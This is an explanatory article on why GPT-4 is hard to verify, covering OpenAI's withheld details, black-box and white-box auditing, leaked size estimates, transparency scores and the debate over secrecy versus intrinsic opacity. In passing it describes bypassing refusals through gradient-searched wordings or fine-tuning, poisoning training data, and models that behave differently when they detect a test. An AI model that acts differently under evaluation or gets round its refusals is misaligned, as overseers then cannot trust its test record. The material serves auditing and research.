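# GPT-4's Undisclosed Details and the Problem of Verifying a Closed AI Model

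## What it takes to check a claim about a language model

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that replies to text with text. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Most people used it through the chat service ChatGPT, while programmers could use an API, which let their own programs send the model text and receive its replies. OpenAI published the model's exam scores and the results of its own safety tests, but did not disclose the model's size, its design or nearly everything about its training. Anyone outside the company who doubted a published figure had only the model's answers and OpenAI's statements as evidence.

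Verifying a claim about a model means checking it against evidence that does not depend on trusting the developer. Some claims are much easier to verify than others. A teacher with a ChatGPT subscription could give GPT-4 a hundred exam questions and mark the answers in an afternoon, but no one in 2023, including the people who built the model, could explain why it gave those answers. GPT-4 was therefore hard to check partly because OpenAI withheld facts and partly because researchers did not yet know how to explain the model's behavior. Distinguishing these two causes requires some knowledge of what a language model consists of.

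### Making a model like GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards, divides the training of GPT models into two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Given a passage, the network computes a probability for every word that could come next. The training software then computes an error, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually follows. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives the next word, "Paris", a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. With a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. After each batch of passages, the software shifts every adjustable number in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

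Those adjustable numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). The weights stay fixed after training ends, and anyone with a copy of them and the code that runs them has a working copy of the model.

Activations are a different set of numbers, which the network computes afresh for each piece of text. A neuron, one unit inside the network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, with weights 0.5 and −1. If one text produces the inputs 4 and 1, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the neuron's activation is 1. If another text produces the inputs 2 and 3, the same weights give 1 − 3 = −2, which a common rule turns into an activation of 0. GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons,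 according to OpenAI's post *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which describes an attempt to explain all of them.

Training compute is the total number of these additions and multiplications over all of training. Each one counts as a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Compute grows with the number of weights and the amount of text, so it roughly measures how much a developer has put into a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute also helps developers forecast results. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the company's launch page for the model, reports that its engineers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code outside the training set by extrapolating from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute.

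Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since documents on the internet do both. The second stage of training addresses this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training adjusts the first model's weights to favour answers with high predicted scores. For GPT-4, OpenAI added a separate safety reward, using a copy of GPT-4 to judge replies to safety-related prompts. It rewarded the model for refusing forbidden requests and also for answering permitted ones, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

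Most of GPT-4's ability seems to come from the first stage, pre-training, by OpenAI's account, and the second stage, RLHF, did not raise its exam results. A model that learned to refuse a request during RLHF may therefore still have the knowledge from pre-training needed to fulfil it. OpenAI had direct evidence of this from comparing GPT-4-early, a version with little safety training, with GPT-4-launch, the version it released. It found that without safety measures the model gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities.

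### What the model can do, how it behaves, and why

OpenAI's claims about the finished model were of different kinds, and each kind calls for its own evidence.

Some claims concern what the model can do. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass to practise, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Repeating such a test requires the questions, the exact wording of the prompts, the marking scheme and the same version of the model. An outsider can assemble most of that, but it is harder to show that the questions were new to the model. If the exam or its answers were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high mark may reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in training but judged its results representative.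 Only OpenAI could check that judgement directly, because doing so would require searching the training data.

Claims about how the model behaves are statements about frequency. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. To check this, someone would need to know which requests the company used, what it counted as a response, and how often GPT-3.5 had complied. An 82% cut could mean a fall from 50 in 100 to 9, or from 10 in 100 to about 2. The checker would also have to submit each request more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The result would hold only for the version tested, because further training can change properties that nobody meant to change. OpenAI noted, for example, that the base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and that the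 second stage of training weakened the match.

The hardest claims to check are about why a model behaves as it does. People who rely on a model's good conduct want to know whether it will last when the wording, the language or the stakes change, and past answers don't cover untried conditions. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. One may refuse a dangerous request because its network detects the danger however it is phrased, and the other because the request contains a word that was common in its safety training. Rewording the request would probably get past the second model but not the first. OpenAI wrote in its neuron post that it might be hard to detect from a model's outputs whether the model uses biased shortcuts or engages in deception.

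Deception by language models sounded speculative in 2023 but is less so now. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report surveys the evidence and was written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. A perfect test record is weak evidence of how such a model will act elsewhere. Evidence about what causes a model's behaviour has to come at least partly from inside the network, and the research that looks for it there is called interpretability.

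### Corporate secrecy and intrinsic opacity

In 2016, seven years before GPT-4 came out, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, described three obstacles to this kind of understanding. Her article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* called them forms of opacity, which keep people from seeing how machine-learning systems reach decisions that affect them. First, a company or government may hide its methods on purpose, for instance to keep an advantage over competitors. Second, the people looking may lack the technical training to understand the system. Third, even a trained reader with all the code and data may not understand it, because of the way machine learning works at a useful scale. One of her examples was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would describe an 8 as two loops, one above the other. The network's units did not divide the task into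 parts like that, and examining them gave no explanation a person would recognise.

Burrell's first and third forms of opacity are the ones that matter for GPT-4. The first, corporate secrecy, exists because a company withholds facts it knows, and disclosure would remove it. The third, intrinsic opacity, would remain even after full disclosure, because nobody can yet say what the network's numbers compute. The second, lack of training, is a real barrier for the public, but most of the people who tried to check GPT-4 were specialists, and an institution that lacks expertise can hire experts.

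We can tell which obstacle is at work by asking whether OpenAI could settle the question by publishing everything it had. The number of weights in GPT-4 is a corporate secret that the company could reveal in one sentence. But OpenAI had no hidden explanation of why GPT-4 refuses one request and grants another. It held every weight and could record any activation, yet two months after the release it still described the field's understanding of how language models work internally as "very limited".

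In practice, secrecy and intrinsic opacity often occur together. Outsiders need a model's weights to begin the work that might reduce its intrinsic opacity, so keeping the weights secret keeps the number of people working on the problem small.

### Black-box and white-box access

How much an outsider can check about a language model depends on the access its developer allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes this access in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and activations and run experiments on them. These experiments include fine-tuning, which is further training, and computing gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one number in the network or its input changed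 slightly. There are also levels in between. Records of the training data and methods are separate, so an auditor could have all of a model's weights without having seen those records.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, treats black-box access (the ability to query a system without seeing inside it) as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and works whatever the system's internal design. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but argue that audits should not rely on them alone. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets have proved unreliable at exposing rare failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). A developer who knows the test in advance can also correct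 the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Black-box access is enough to test how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests for instructions to make a toxic chemical, picked at random from a large pool of such requests, and the model refuses every time. The tester can then say with 95% confidence, without taking anyone's word for it, that the model would comply with at most about 1 in 100 requests from that pool. If even one cleverly worded prompt got the model to comply, that would disprove a claim that it always refuses.

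A tester cannot use the 300 refusals to estimate how often the model would refuse requests unlike those in the pool, such as the same question in another language or split into innocent-looking steps. The tester also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's own training or from a separate filter that screens the conversation, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, someone on the outside cannot study the two separately. It is also unclear from a refusal whether the model lacks the instructions or has them but doesn't output them.

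White-box access lets a tester investigate most of these questions. The tester can run the model without the filter and use gradients to search for wordings that bypass the refusal, which is far more efficient than guessing. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples of compliance would show how easily the refusal can be removed. If the model then produced correct instructions that were not in the examples, the knowledge was probably already in the model. If it produced nothing useful, that would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was missing, because different examples might have worked. The tester can also record activations during a refusal, compare them with those for a harmless question about chemistry, and change some of them to see whether the refusal disappears.

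Even so, the tester would have no guarantee, because finding neurons that are active when the model refuses does not reveal everything that could switch the refusal off. OpenAI gave a similar caution about its own neuron research, saying that an explanation that fitted a neuron well might describe only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. A company can tell the tester about the filter, but no company could yet fully explain the refusal itself.

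### Three dates

- August 2022: GPT-4 "finished training", in the words of OpenAI. This must refer to pre-training, or to an early version, because the company went on adjusting the model's behaviour afterwards. It also began recruiting outside experts that month to look for faults, and by its own account spent six months on tuning before the release.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4. Willison (2023) copied part of the announcement to his blog the same day.
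- 9 May 2023: eight weeks after the release, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published the research behind OpenAI's neuron post. The team, all at OpenAI, had used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a model whose weights were already public.

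## What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 and why

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the main public record of how the company built GPT-4. Most of its 98 pages cover test results and risks. Section 2, which covers how the model was made, is two paragraphs long.

### The two paragraphs

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, a type of network that uses other words in a passage to process each word. Nearly all large language models are Transformers. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in documents, using licensed data and publicly available data such as internet text. It then tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A specialist could have guessed most of this, because it was also true of competing models.

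OpenAI then listed what it was leaving out. It published a few details about these items on its launch page, and Kahn (2023) got a few more from its researchers for *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, an article in the magazine Fortune.

- Architecture, including model size: the number of weights and the way the network's parts fit together. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the model's increased size was probably part of the reason for its better accuracy, but gave no figure.
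- Hardware: the type and number of chips. The launch page mentions a supercomputer that OpenAI designed together with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
- Training compute: OpenAI gave no figure anywhere.
- Dataset construction: the sources, the amount of text from each, and the filtering. OpenAI described a web-scale collection that included right and wrong solutions to maths problems and a great variety of ideologies. The vast majority of it dated from before October 2021.
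- Training method: Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Fortune that the second stage of training used feedback from ChatGPT users and conversations that GPT-4 itself had generated.

The list closes with "or similar", which leaves its limits to the company. The weights are not on it, but OpenAI kept those too.

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details about GPT-4: "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. It applied both reasons to everything it withheld, without saying which details were dangerous to publish and which were only valuable to competitors.

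OpenAI committed to independent auditing of its technology. It also planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not promise to let them check its claims about GPT-4 or to publish their advice, and it set no date.

OpenAI had been much more open about earlier models. In 2019 it published the size of GPT-2 immediately, even though it cited fear of misuse when it withheld the dataset, the training code and, for some months, the full weights. In 2020 it withheld the weights of GPT-3 but published its parameter count, architecture, training compute and a table of its datasets. Outsiders could therefore estimate what GPT-3 had cost to train and tell roughly what kinds of text it had been trained on.

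### A forecast that readers could not recompute

OpenAI did publish one engineering result in some detail, though its account was only partial: it used small models to predict how GPT-4 would turn out. The company wanted these predictions because a training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings.

The first prediction was of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI trained small models by the same methods, measured their loss on the company's own code and fitted this curve:

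L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, L is the final loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. As an example with invented values, suppose that a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1, and that GPT-4's compute is 1 unit. GPT-4 would then have a loss of 1.2, and a model with a ten-thousandth of its compute would have a loss of 0.2 × 2.51 + 1, or about 1.5. OpenAI made its real prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using partial results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

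The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short programs in the language Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI found that the rates roughly followed a power law:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

The left-hand side is the negative of the average logarithm of the pass rate on each problem in a group P. It is 0 for a model that always solves every problem, and it rises as the model fails more often. On the right, α and k are positive constants. If α were 0.4 and k were 0.2, a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would score about 1.6, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 20%. GPT-4 would score 0.4, or about 67%.

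OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted the result for only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI measured compute on both plots as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so GPT-4 sits at 1 and the smaller models sit below 1. It did not give the values of a, b, c, α or k. These units completely hide the actual amount of compute. Suppose GPT-4 used K operations and a smaller model used a fraction x of that. The loss formula becomes a(Kx)^b + c, which equals (aK^b)x^b + c. This is the same curve with a different first constant, so a K of 10^24 and a K of 10^26 would give identical plots.

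A reader could measure the points on the plot and fit a curve through them. That would test OpenAI's curve-fitting, but the reader would still have to trust the company about the points. To check those, an outsider would need the smaller models or their training records, as well as the private code on which OpenAI measured the loss. The outsider would also need proof that the prediction came before the result, since a developer could try several curves and publish the one that worked. OpenAI wrote that it registered its HumanEval predictions before training ended, but it named no outside party that held them. There is no sign that it cheated. OpenAI could have proved when it made the predictions by leaving a sealed copy with a university, without hurting its competitive position.

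OpenAI presented its forecasting of GPT-4's performance as part of safety, arguing that developers should know what a model will be able to do before they build it. It also conceded that some abilities remain hard to predict. On the hindsight neglect task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Even a fully documented forecast of the model's loss would not have predicted whether it would have dangerous abilities.

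### Sutskever's explanations

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, explained the secrecy several times in the six weeks after the release. He told Kahn that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He said that limiting information about how models are made would become important for safety later, when models could easily do harm.

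*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, by Vincent, reports that Sutskever gave the same order of priority in an interview with the technology site The Verge, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to make, and many other companies wanted to make the same thing.

In April, an interviewer at Stanford University asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had closed its models because of the danger or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever replied that current capabilities were "still not that high", so safety was not yet the reason for the decision. He said the field was in a competitive phase, and that safety would one day be the obvious and immediate reason.

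These were remarks in interviews, and others at OpenAI may have weighed the reasons differently, but the remarks are consistent and came from the person in charge of the company's research. By his account, one of the two reasons in section 2 mattered little in March 2023.

Fear of lawsuits may have been another reason, though section 2 doesn't mention it. Vincent noted this suggestion, since text from the web probably includes copyrighted material and artists were already suing the makers of image generators. When asked about it, Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether the company could state definitively that the data included no pirated material. His silence doesn't prove that it did, but fear of lawsuits remains a possible explanation.

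### Whether the details would have helped misuse

Sutskever's safety argument was mostly about giving away models. At Stanford he imagined an AI that could set up a biological research lab on request, renting the space, hiring the technicians and collecting the results by itself. Anyone with the weights of such a system could run it without supervision and train away its refusals. Someone who knows only the number of weights can't do either, so the argument has to be tested separately for each item on OpenAI's list.

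Knowing GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute would have been of almost no use to someone who wanted its help with a crime, because that person would still have had to type the request into ChatGPT. A rival laboratory would have learned how large a budget had produced this level of performance, and could have skipped some failed experiments. OpenAI could answer that faster rivals are a danger, because some will be careless and all may cut testing short to keep up. This is a serious argument, but it concerns harm that comes through competition, so it gives no reason to keep the figures from an auditor who is bound to secrecy.

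Similarly, details of the architecture might suggest weak points to an attacker, but most methods of exploiting them also require the weights.

Safety is a stronger reason for withholding some details of GPT-4's training data than others. With an exact list of websites, someone could plant misleading text for the next model to learn from, and a full description of the filters would reveal what they had missed. A table giving the rough shares of web pages, books and code would carry little of this risk, and OpenAI had published such a table for GPT-3. A table for GPT-4 would have helped rivals, and perhaps copyright holders.

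Competition explains OpenAI's choices about what to disclose much better than safety does. Of all the items, the training method is probably the most directly connected to misuse, because knowing how a developer taught a model to refuse may help people get around the refusals. Yet OpenAI disclosed more about it than about any other item, describing the separate safety reward and even printing some of the harmful prompts from its tests. It withheld the parameter count, which would hardly help anyone misuse the model.

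### Leaks and estimates of size and compute

On 10 July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a paywalled account of GPT-4's design, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Patel and Wong (2023) argued in it that OpenAI kept the design closed because others could replicate it, not because of any existential risk to humanity. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to have equally capable models soon. This is an outside opinion about OpenAI's motives, though it fits what Sutskever had said.

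The details soon leaked onto Twitter. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, more than ten times the size of GPT-3. It describes a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of several alternative blocks in the network. GPT-4 supposedly had 16 of these experts, with about 111 billion parameters each, and used two at a time. *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a roundup by the software company Klu, adds that training used about 13 trillion tokens and 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. The research institute Epoch AI also estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these numbers.

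Anyone can check whether the figures are consistent. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For two experts of 111 billion parameters each and 13 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and the parts of the network that every token passes through would add somewhat to that. An A100 chip can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so 25,000 of them could do at most about 6.4 × 10^25 in 95 days. The claimed total would mean that the chips ran at about a third of their maximum speed, which is believable for a run of this size.

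The leaked numbers are consistent with each other, so they describe a model that someone could have built. But they may not describe GPT-4, because a single source who was mistaken or made them up could also produce consistent numbers. Agreement between later estimates adds little evidence if they start from the same leak.

If the figures are right, they would provide a scale for OpenAI's forecast plot, where a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. But they would not let anyone check the company's safety claims. Knowing the number of experts in the network, for example, would not show whether GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

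### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023 a team led from Stanford University began to measure what AI companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers foundation models, which are large models like GPT-4 that serve as the base for many products. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessors use the available documents to answer 100 questions about a company's flagship model, and they give one point for each sufficient disclosure. In the first two editions, 32 questions concerned the resources that went into the model, 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

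The first edition used only public information about ten companies. The average score was 37, and the top score, according to Fortune (2023), was 54, for Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI, with GPT-4, was among the four companies well above the average. A company could rank high even if its disclosure was very uneven. Hugging Face, for example, came second with 53 for BLOOMZ, a model with public weights, but scored 0% on risk.

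For the second edition, in May 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. The entry for GPT-4, *OpenAI* (2024), by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), records no new disclosure on any of the 65 indicators about resources and the model itself. The assessors had to rely on what OpenAI had published by 2023, so GPT-4's record on these indicators hardly changed between editions. GPT-4 earned 7 of the 32 points for resources and 20 of the 33 for the model.

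| Subject | GPT-4's points, 2024 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2 of 10 | Points for curation and for filtering harmful content; none for size or sources |
| Workers who prepare data | 1 of 7 | A point for labour protections; none for wages or employers |
| Outside access to data | 0 of 2 | No access of any kind |
| Computing resources | 1 of 7 | A point for naming the owner of the hardware; none for compute or energy |
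| Development process and data safeguards | 3 of 6 | Points for training stages, their aims and privacy measures |
| Basic facts about the model | 3 of 6 | Points for types of input and output; none for size or architecture |
| Access to the model | 2 of 3 | Black-box access, but no weights |
| Capabilities and limitations | 7 of 8 | All five points on capabilities |
| Risks and safeguards | 7 of 12 | Points for describing them; fewer for tests that others can repeat |
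| Trustworthiness and running costs | 1 of 4 | A point for testing whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy |

The zeros for size, compute and data sources follow from section 2, and the assessors repeatedly quoted its key sentence as their justification. A model size or compute total rounded to one significant figure would have earned the point. OpenAI may have taken advice from third parties in the fourteen months after the release, but it had still not published these figures.

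Some of the points lost on safeguards matter more for verification than the better-known missing figures, such as the parameter count. The assessors gave no points for the reproducibility of OpenAI's tests on unintentional harm, because the company had not described the prompts precisely enough for anyone to repeat the tests. They also judged that outsiders could not evaluate the safety training, since they had no access to GPT-4-early, the version from before most of that training. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's comparison of the two versions on trust, and publishing the parameter count would not have helped them check it.

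The index measures whether a company has disclosed information, and the assessors do not check whether that information is true. OpenAI received a point for detecting machine-written text after it explained that it had withdrawn its detector because it was inaccurate. This rule makes sense for measuring openness, but a high total does not mean that anyone has verified the model.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in the latest edition, published in December 2025. The average score, which had risen to 58 in 2024, fell to about 41. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. OpenAI lost 14 points and placed in a middle group of seven companies averaging 36. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, it dropped from second to fifth.

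Part of the fall occurred because the team rewrote the questions and set stricter standards for several of them. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, ranked in the exact middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

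### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI's 2025 score was based on o3, and the company prepared the report on that model, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that OpenAI scored zero on basic information about the model, as did Amazon, Google, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. GPT-4 had earned points in this area for its types of input and output, but the new edition combines those with size, components and architecture in a single question. The zero therefore doesn't show that OpenAI disclosed less about o3 than about GPT-4, but it does show that OpenAI, like several other developers, could still withhold a flagship model's size in 2025.

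OpenAI did release the weights of two later models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Anyone can download them, verify their size by counting the parameters, and study their architecture. The release is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's prediction to The Verge that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. The disagreement continued in 2026, when the American government debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

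OpenAI did not publish the training data for its two open models, which is normal practice. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

European law now requires a public summary of training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that in March 2026 they found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They found five from other developers and judged four of them good enough. Some came from small open-source teams, so it is hard to argue that the task is too difficult for a company of OpenAI's size.

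## Two arguments from GPT-4's opacity in 2023

In the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, critics called it a black box for two reasons. Some blamed OpenAI's secrecy, while others said the model was intrinsically opaque and that even OpenAI did not understand it.

### The argument from secrecy

Critics of OpenAI's secrecy made several separate complaints, which fit together as follows:

1. To find a model's biases, build safeguards for it or do science on it, people need to know what it learned from and how its makers designed it.
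2. OpenAI has not told outsiders these things about GPT-4.
3. Therefore outsiders cannot do this work properly on GPT-4.

Ben Schmidt, vice-president of information design at Nomic AI, made the point about bias on the day of the release, in a Twitter thread that he reposted as *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023). He argued that a model picks up the prejudices in its training text, so anyone deciding where not to use it needs to know what that text was. He also had reasons to distrust OpenAI's choices. The company had used upvotes on the forum Reddit to find good web pages for GPT-2, and it later used that collection as a standard for filtering GPT-3's data. Schmidt's team had just mapped a public recreation of the GPT-2 collection and found awful material in it very easily.

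The table of datasets that OpenAI published for GPT-3 would not have satisfied him. He told Gizmodo that 16% of GPT-3's data came from two sources that the company called only "Books1" and "Books2".

Schmidt told Vincent that he would not trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. Someone who knows about that gap can keep the car off snowy roads without understanding its neural network. Similarly, a hospital that knew GPT-4 was trained on little Polish medical text would know to test it in Polish before using it.

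William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, made the point about safeguards. He asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever partly agreed, telling Vincent that there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards, because the field would learn more if more people studied the models.

The most detailed argument concerning science is Anna Rogers's *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023), written with help from nine colleagues in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Rogers counts a model as open if people can download it, run it offline and keep sharing it after the provider withdraws it, and if each version comes with a record of its training data. She counts all others as closed. She proposed that reviewers of scientific papers should never require comparison with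 a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible.

Suppose a team invents a training technique and its model beats GPT-4 by five points on some test. To credit the technique, the team must show that GPT-4 does not already use it and that the five points did not come from a difference in size or data, or from luck in the random numbers used to start training. OpenAI had published none of the information needed to show this. Rogers wrote that the team could learn from GPT-4's score only that some unspecified combination of current methods and data can reach it.

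Her best example is chess. People were surprised that ChatGPT could play, though badly, because it is supposed to be a language model. If its training data contained many recorded games, the finding is unsurprising, since predicting a plausible next move is then the same task as predicting a plausible next word. Without access to the data, outsiders cannot tell whether the experiment revealed something about language models or only that the internet contains many recorded chess games.

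Rogers also worried that publishing a closed model's faults might make them harder to see, because the company can correct the outputs a paper reports without fixing the cause. OpenAI, for instance, made the pictures from its image generator DALL-E 2 look more diverse by randomly adding words for gender and identity to prompts. Rogers still thought independent study of commercial systems was necessary. Her rule covers only what scientists must compare their work with, so it would not stop anyone from testing GPT-4 for harm.

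Arthur Spirling, a political scientist at New York University who uses language models in his own work, extended the complaint beyond computer science in an article for *Nature*. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* reports his objection that companies don't allow independent inspection of their models and might change the training data or their business models at any time. A political scientist who used such a model to sort speeches by topic might be unable to repeat the work a year later.

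### The argument from intrinsic opacity

The other argument starts from what OpenAI itself did not know:

1. To verify how a model will behave in conditions that nobody has tried, someone must be able to explain or predict its behaviour.
2. GPT-4's makers know its data and design, and they cannot do this.
3. Therefore giving outsiders the same facts would not let them verify it either.

The best-known statement of the second premise is in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, warned of systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", and called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI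 researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

They offered little evidence for that claim. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gave much more. Samuel Bowman, who worked at New York University and at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, was summarising views he believed were common among people who build such models.

He wrote that no technique in early 2023 could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of connections, so he expected any precise explanation to be too complex for a person to follow. Simpler methods had a poor record, and researchers had later found several to be severely misleading. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because its explanations can be wrong too.

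Bowman pointed out that a forecast of a model's loss, such as the one OpenAI made for GPT-4, is little help in predicting which particular skills the model will have. For example, several months after OpenAI had made GPT-3 widely available, people discovered that it did much better on hard problems if they asked it to write out its reasoning. Adding an instruction such as "think step by step" could let a model solve whole categories of maths problems that it otherwise failed. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and architecture, but these details had not led anyone to expect the improvement. Bowman knew of no test or analysis that could rule out similar surprises in a new model before its release.

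Some of the unpredictability probably comes from how people score tests. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets a mark only if every digit is right. If a larger model raises the chance of getting each digit right from 70% to 95%, and the digits are independent, the share of correct answers jumps from 0.7^10, about 3%, to 0.95^10, about 60%. Scoring each digit separately would show steady improvement. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding results suggests that developers can predict some skills, but they have to choose a skill to measure, so they can't forecast performance on a task nobody has thought of.

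The two sides were closer to each other than their arguments were. Neither Bowman nor the letter's signatories concluded that disclosure would be useless. The signatories wanted independent outside experts to audit AI development, and Bowman listed secrecy about training as an obstacle to science. Schmidt agreed that networks like GPT-4 are "notoriously black boxes" and accused OpenAI of extending the mystery.

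### Bender's reply and the models published in full

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the open letter. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, she replied that people could understand these models if companies were open about their training data and architecture. A reporter for The Stack made the stronger claim that the models were opaque "only because" their makers withheld the details.

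The statement that Bender signed with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (DAIR Institute, 2023) is more careful and more persuasive. The four had written a well-known paper in 2021 on the dangers of large language models. They asked for laws that would make companies document and disclose their training data and architectures, but did not promise that this would let anyone explain the models. They mainly argued that companies should be responsible for what their products do, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts attention from the companies to the products. The argument from intrinsic opacity does not weaken this point, because a court can hold a company liable for a product it does not fully understand.

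People could already test the stronger claim, that disclosure would bring understanding, in 2023, because some developers had published nearly everything about their models. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters in its largest version, about as many as GPT-3. Anyone can download the weights, and Rogers recommended the model partly because it comes with a description of its training text and a tool for searching that text. She noted that reproducing BLOOM would take a supercomputer but is possible in principle. Pythia, a family of smaller models from the research group EleutherAI, followed in April 2023. The release also included copies of each model saved at many points during training, so that others could study how it had changed.

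Bowman wrote that experts could not interpret language models, and he was right to make no exception for open ones. Someone with BLOOM's weights and training text still could not give a general account of why it produced one answer and not another. Openness might still help in the long run, since BLOOM had been public for less than a year and fewer people had a reason to study it than would have studied an open GPT-4. But researchers could not explain GPT-2 either, though it is about a hundredth of BLOOM's size and its full weights had been public since 2019.

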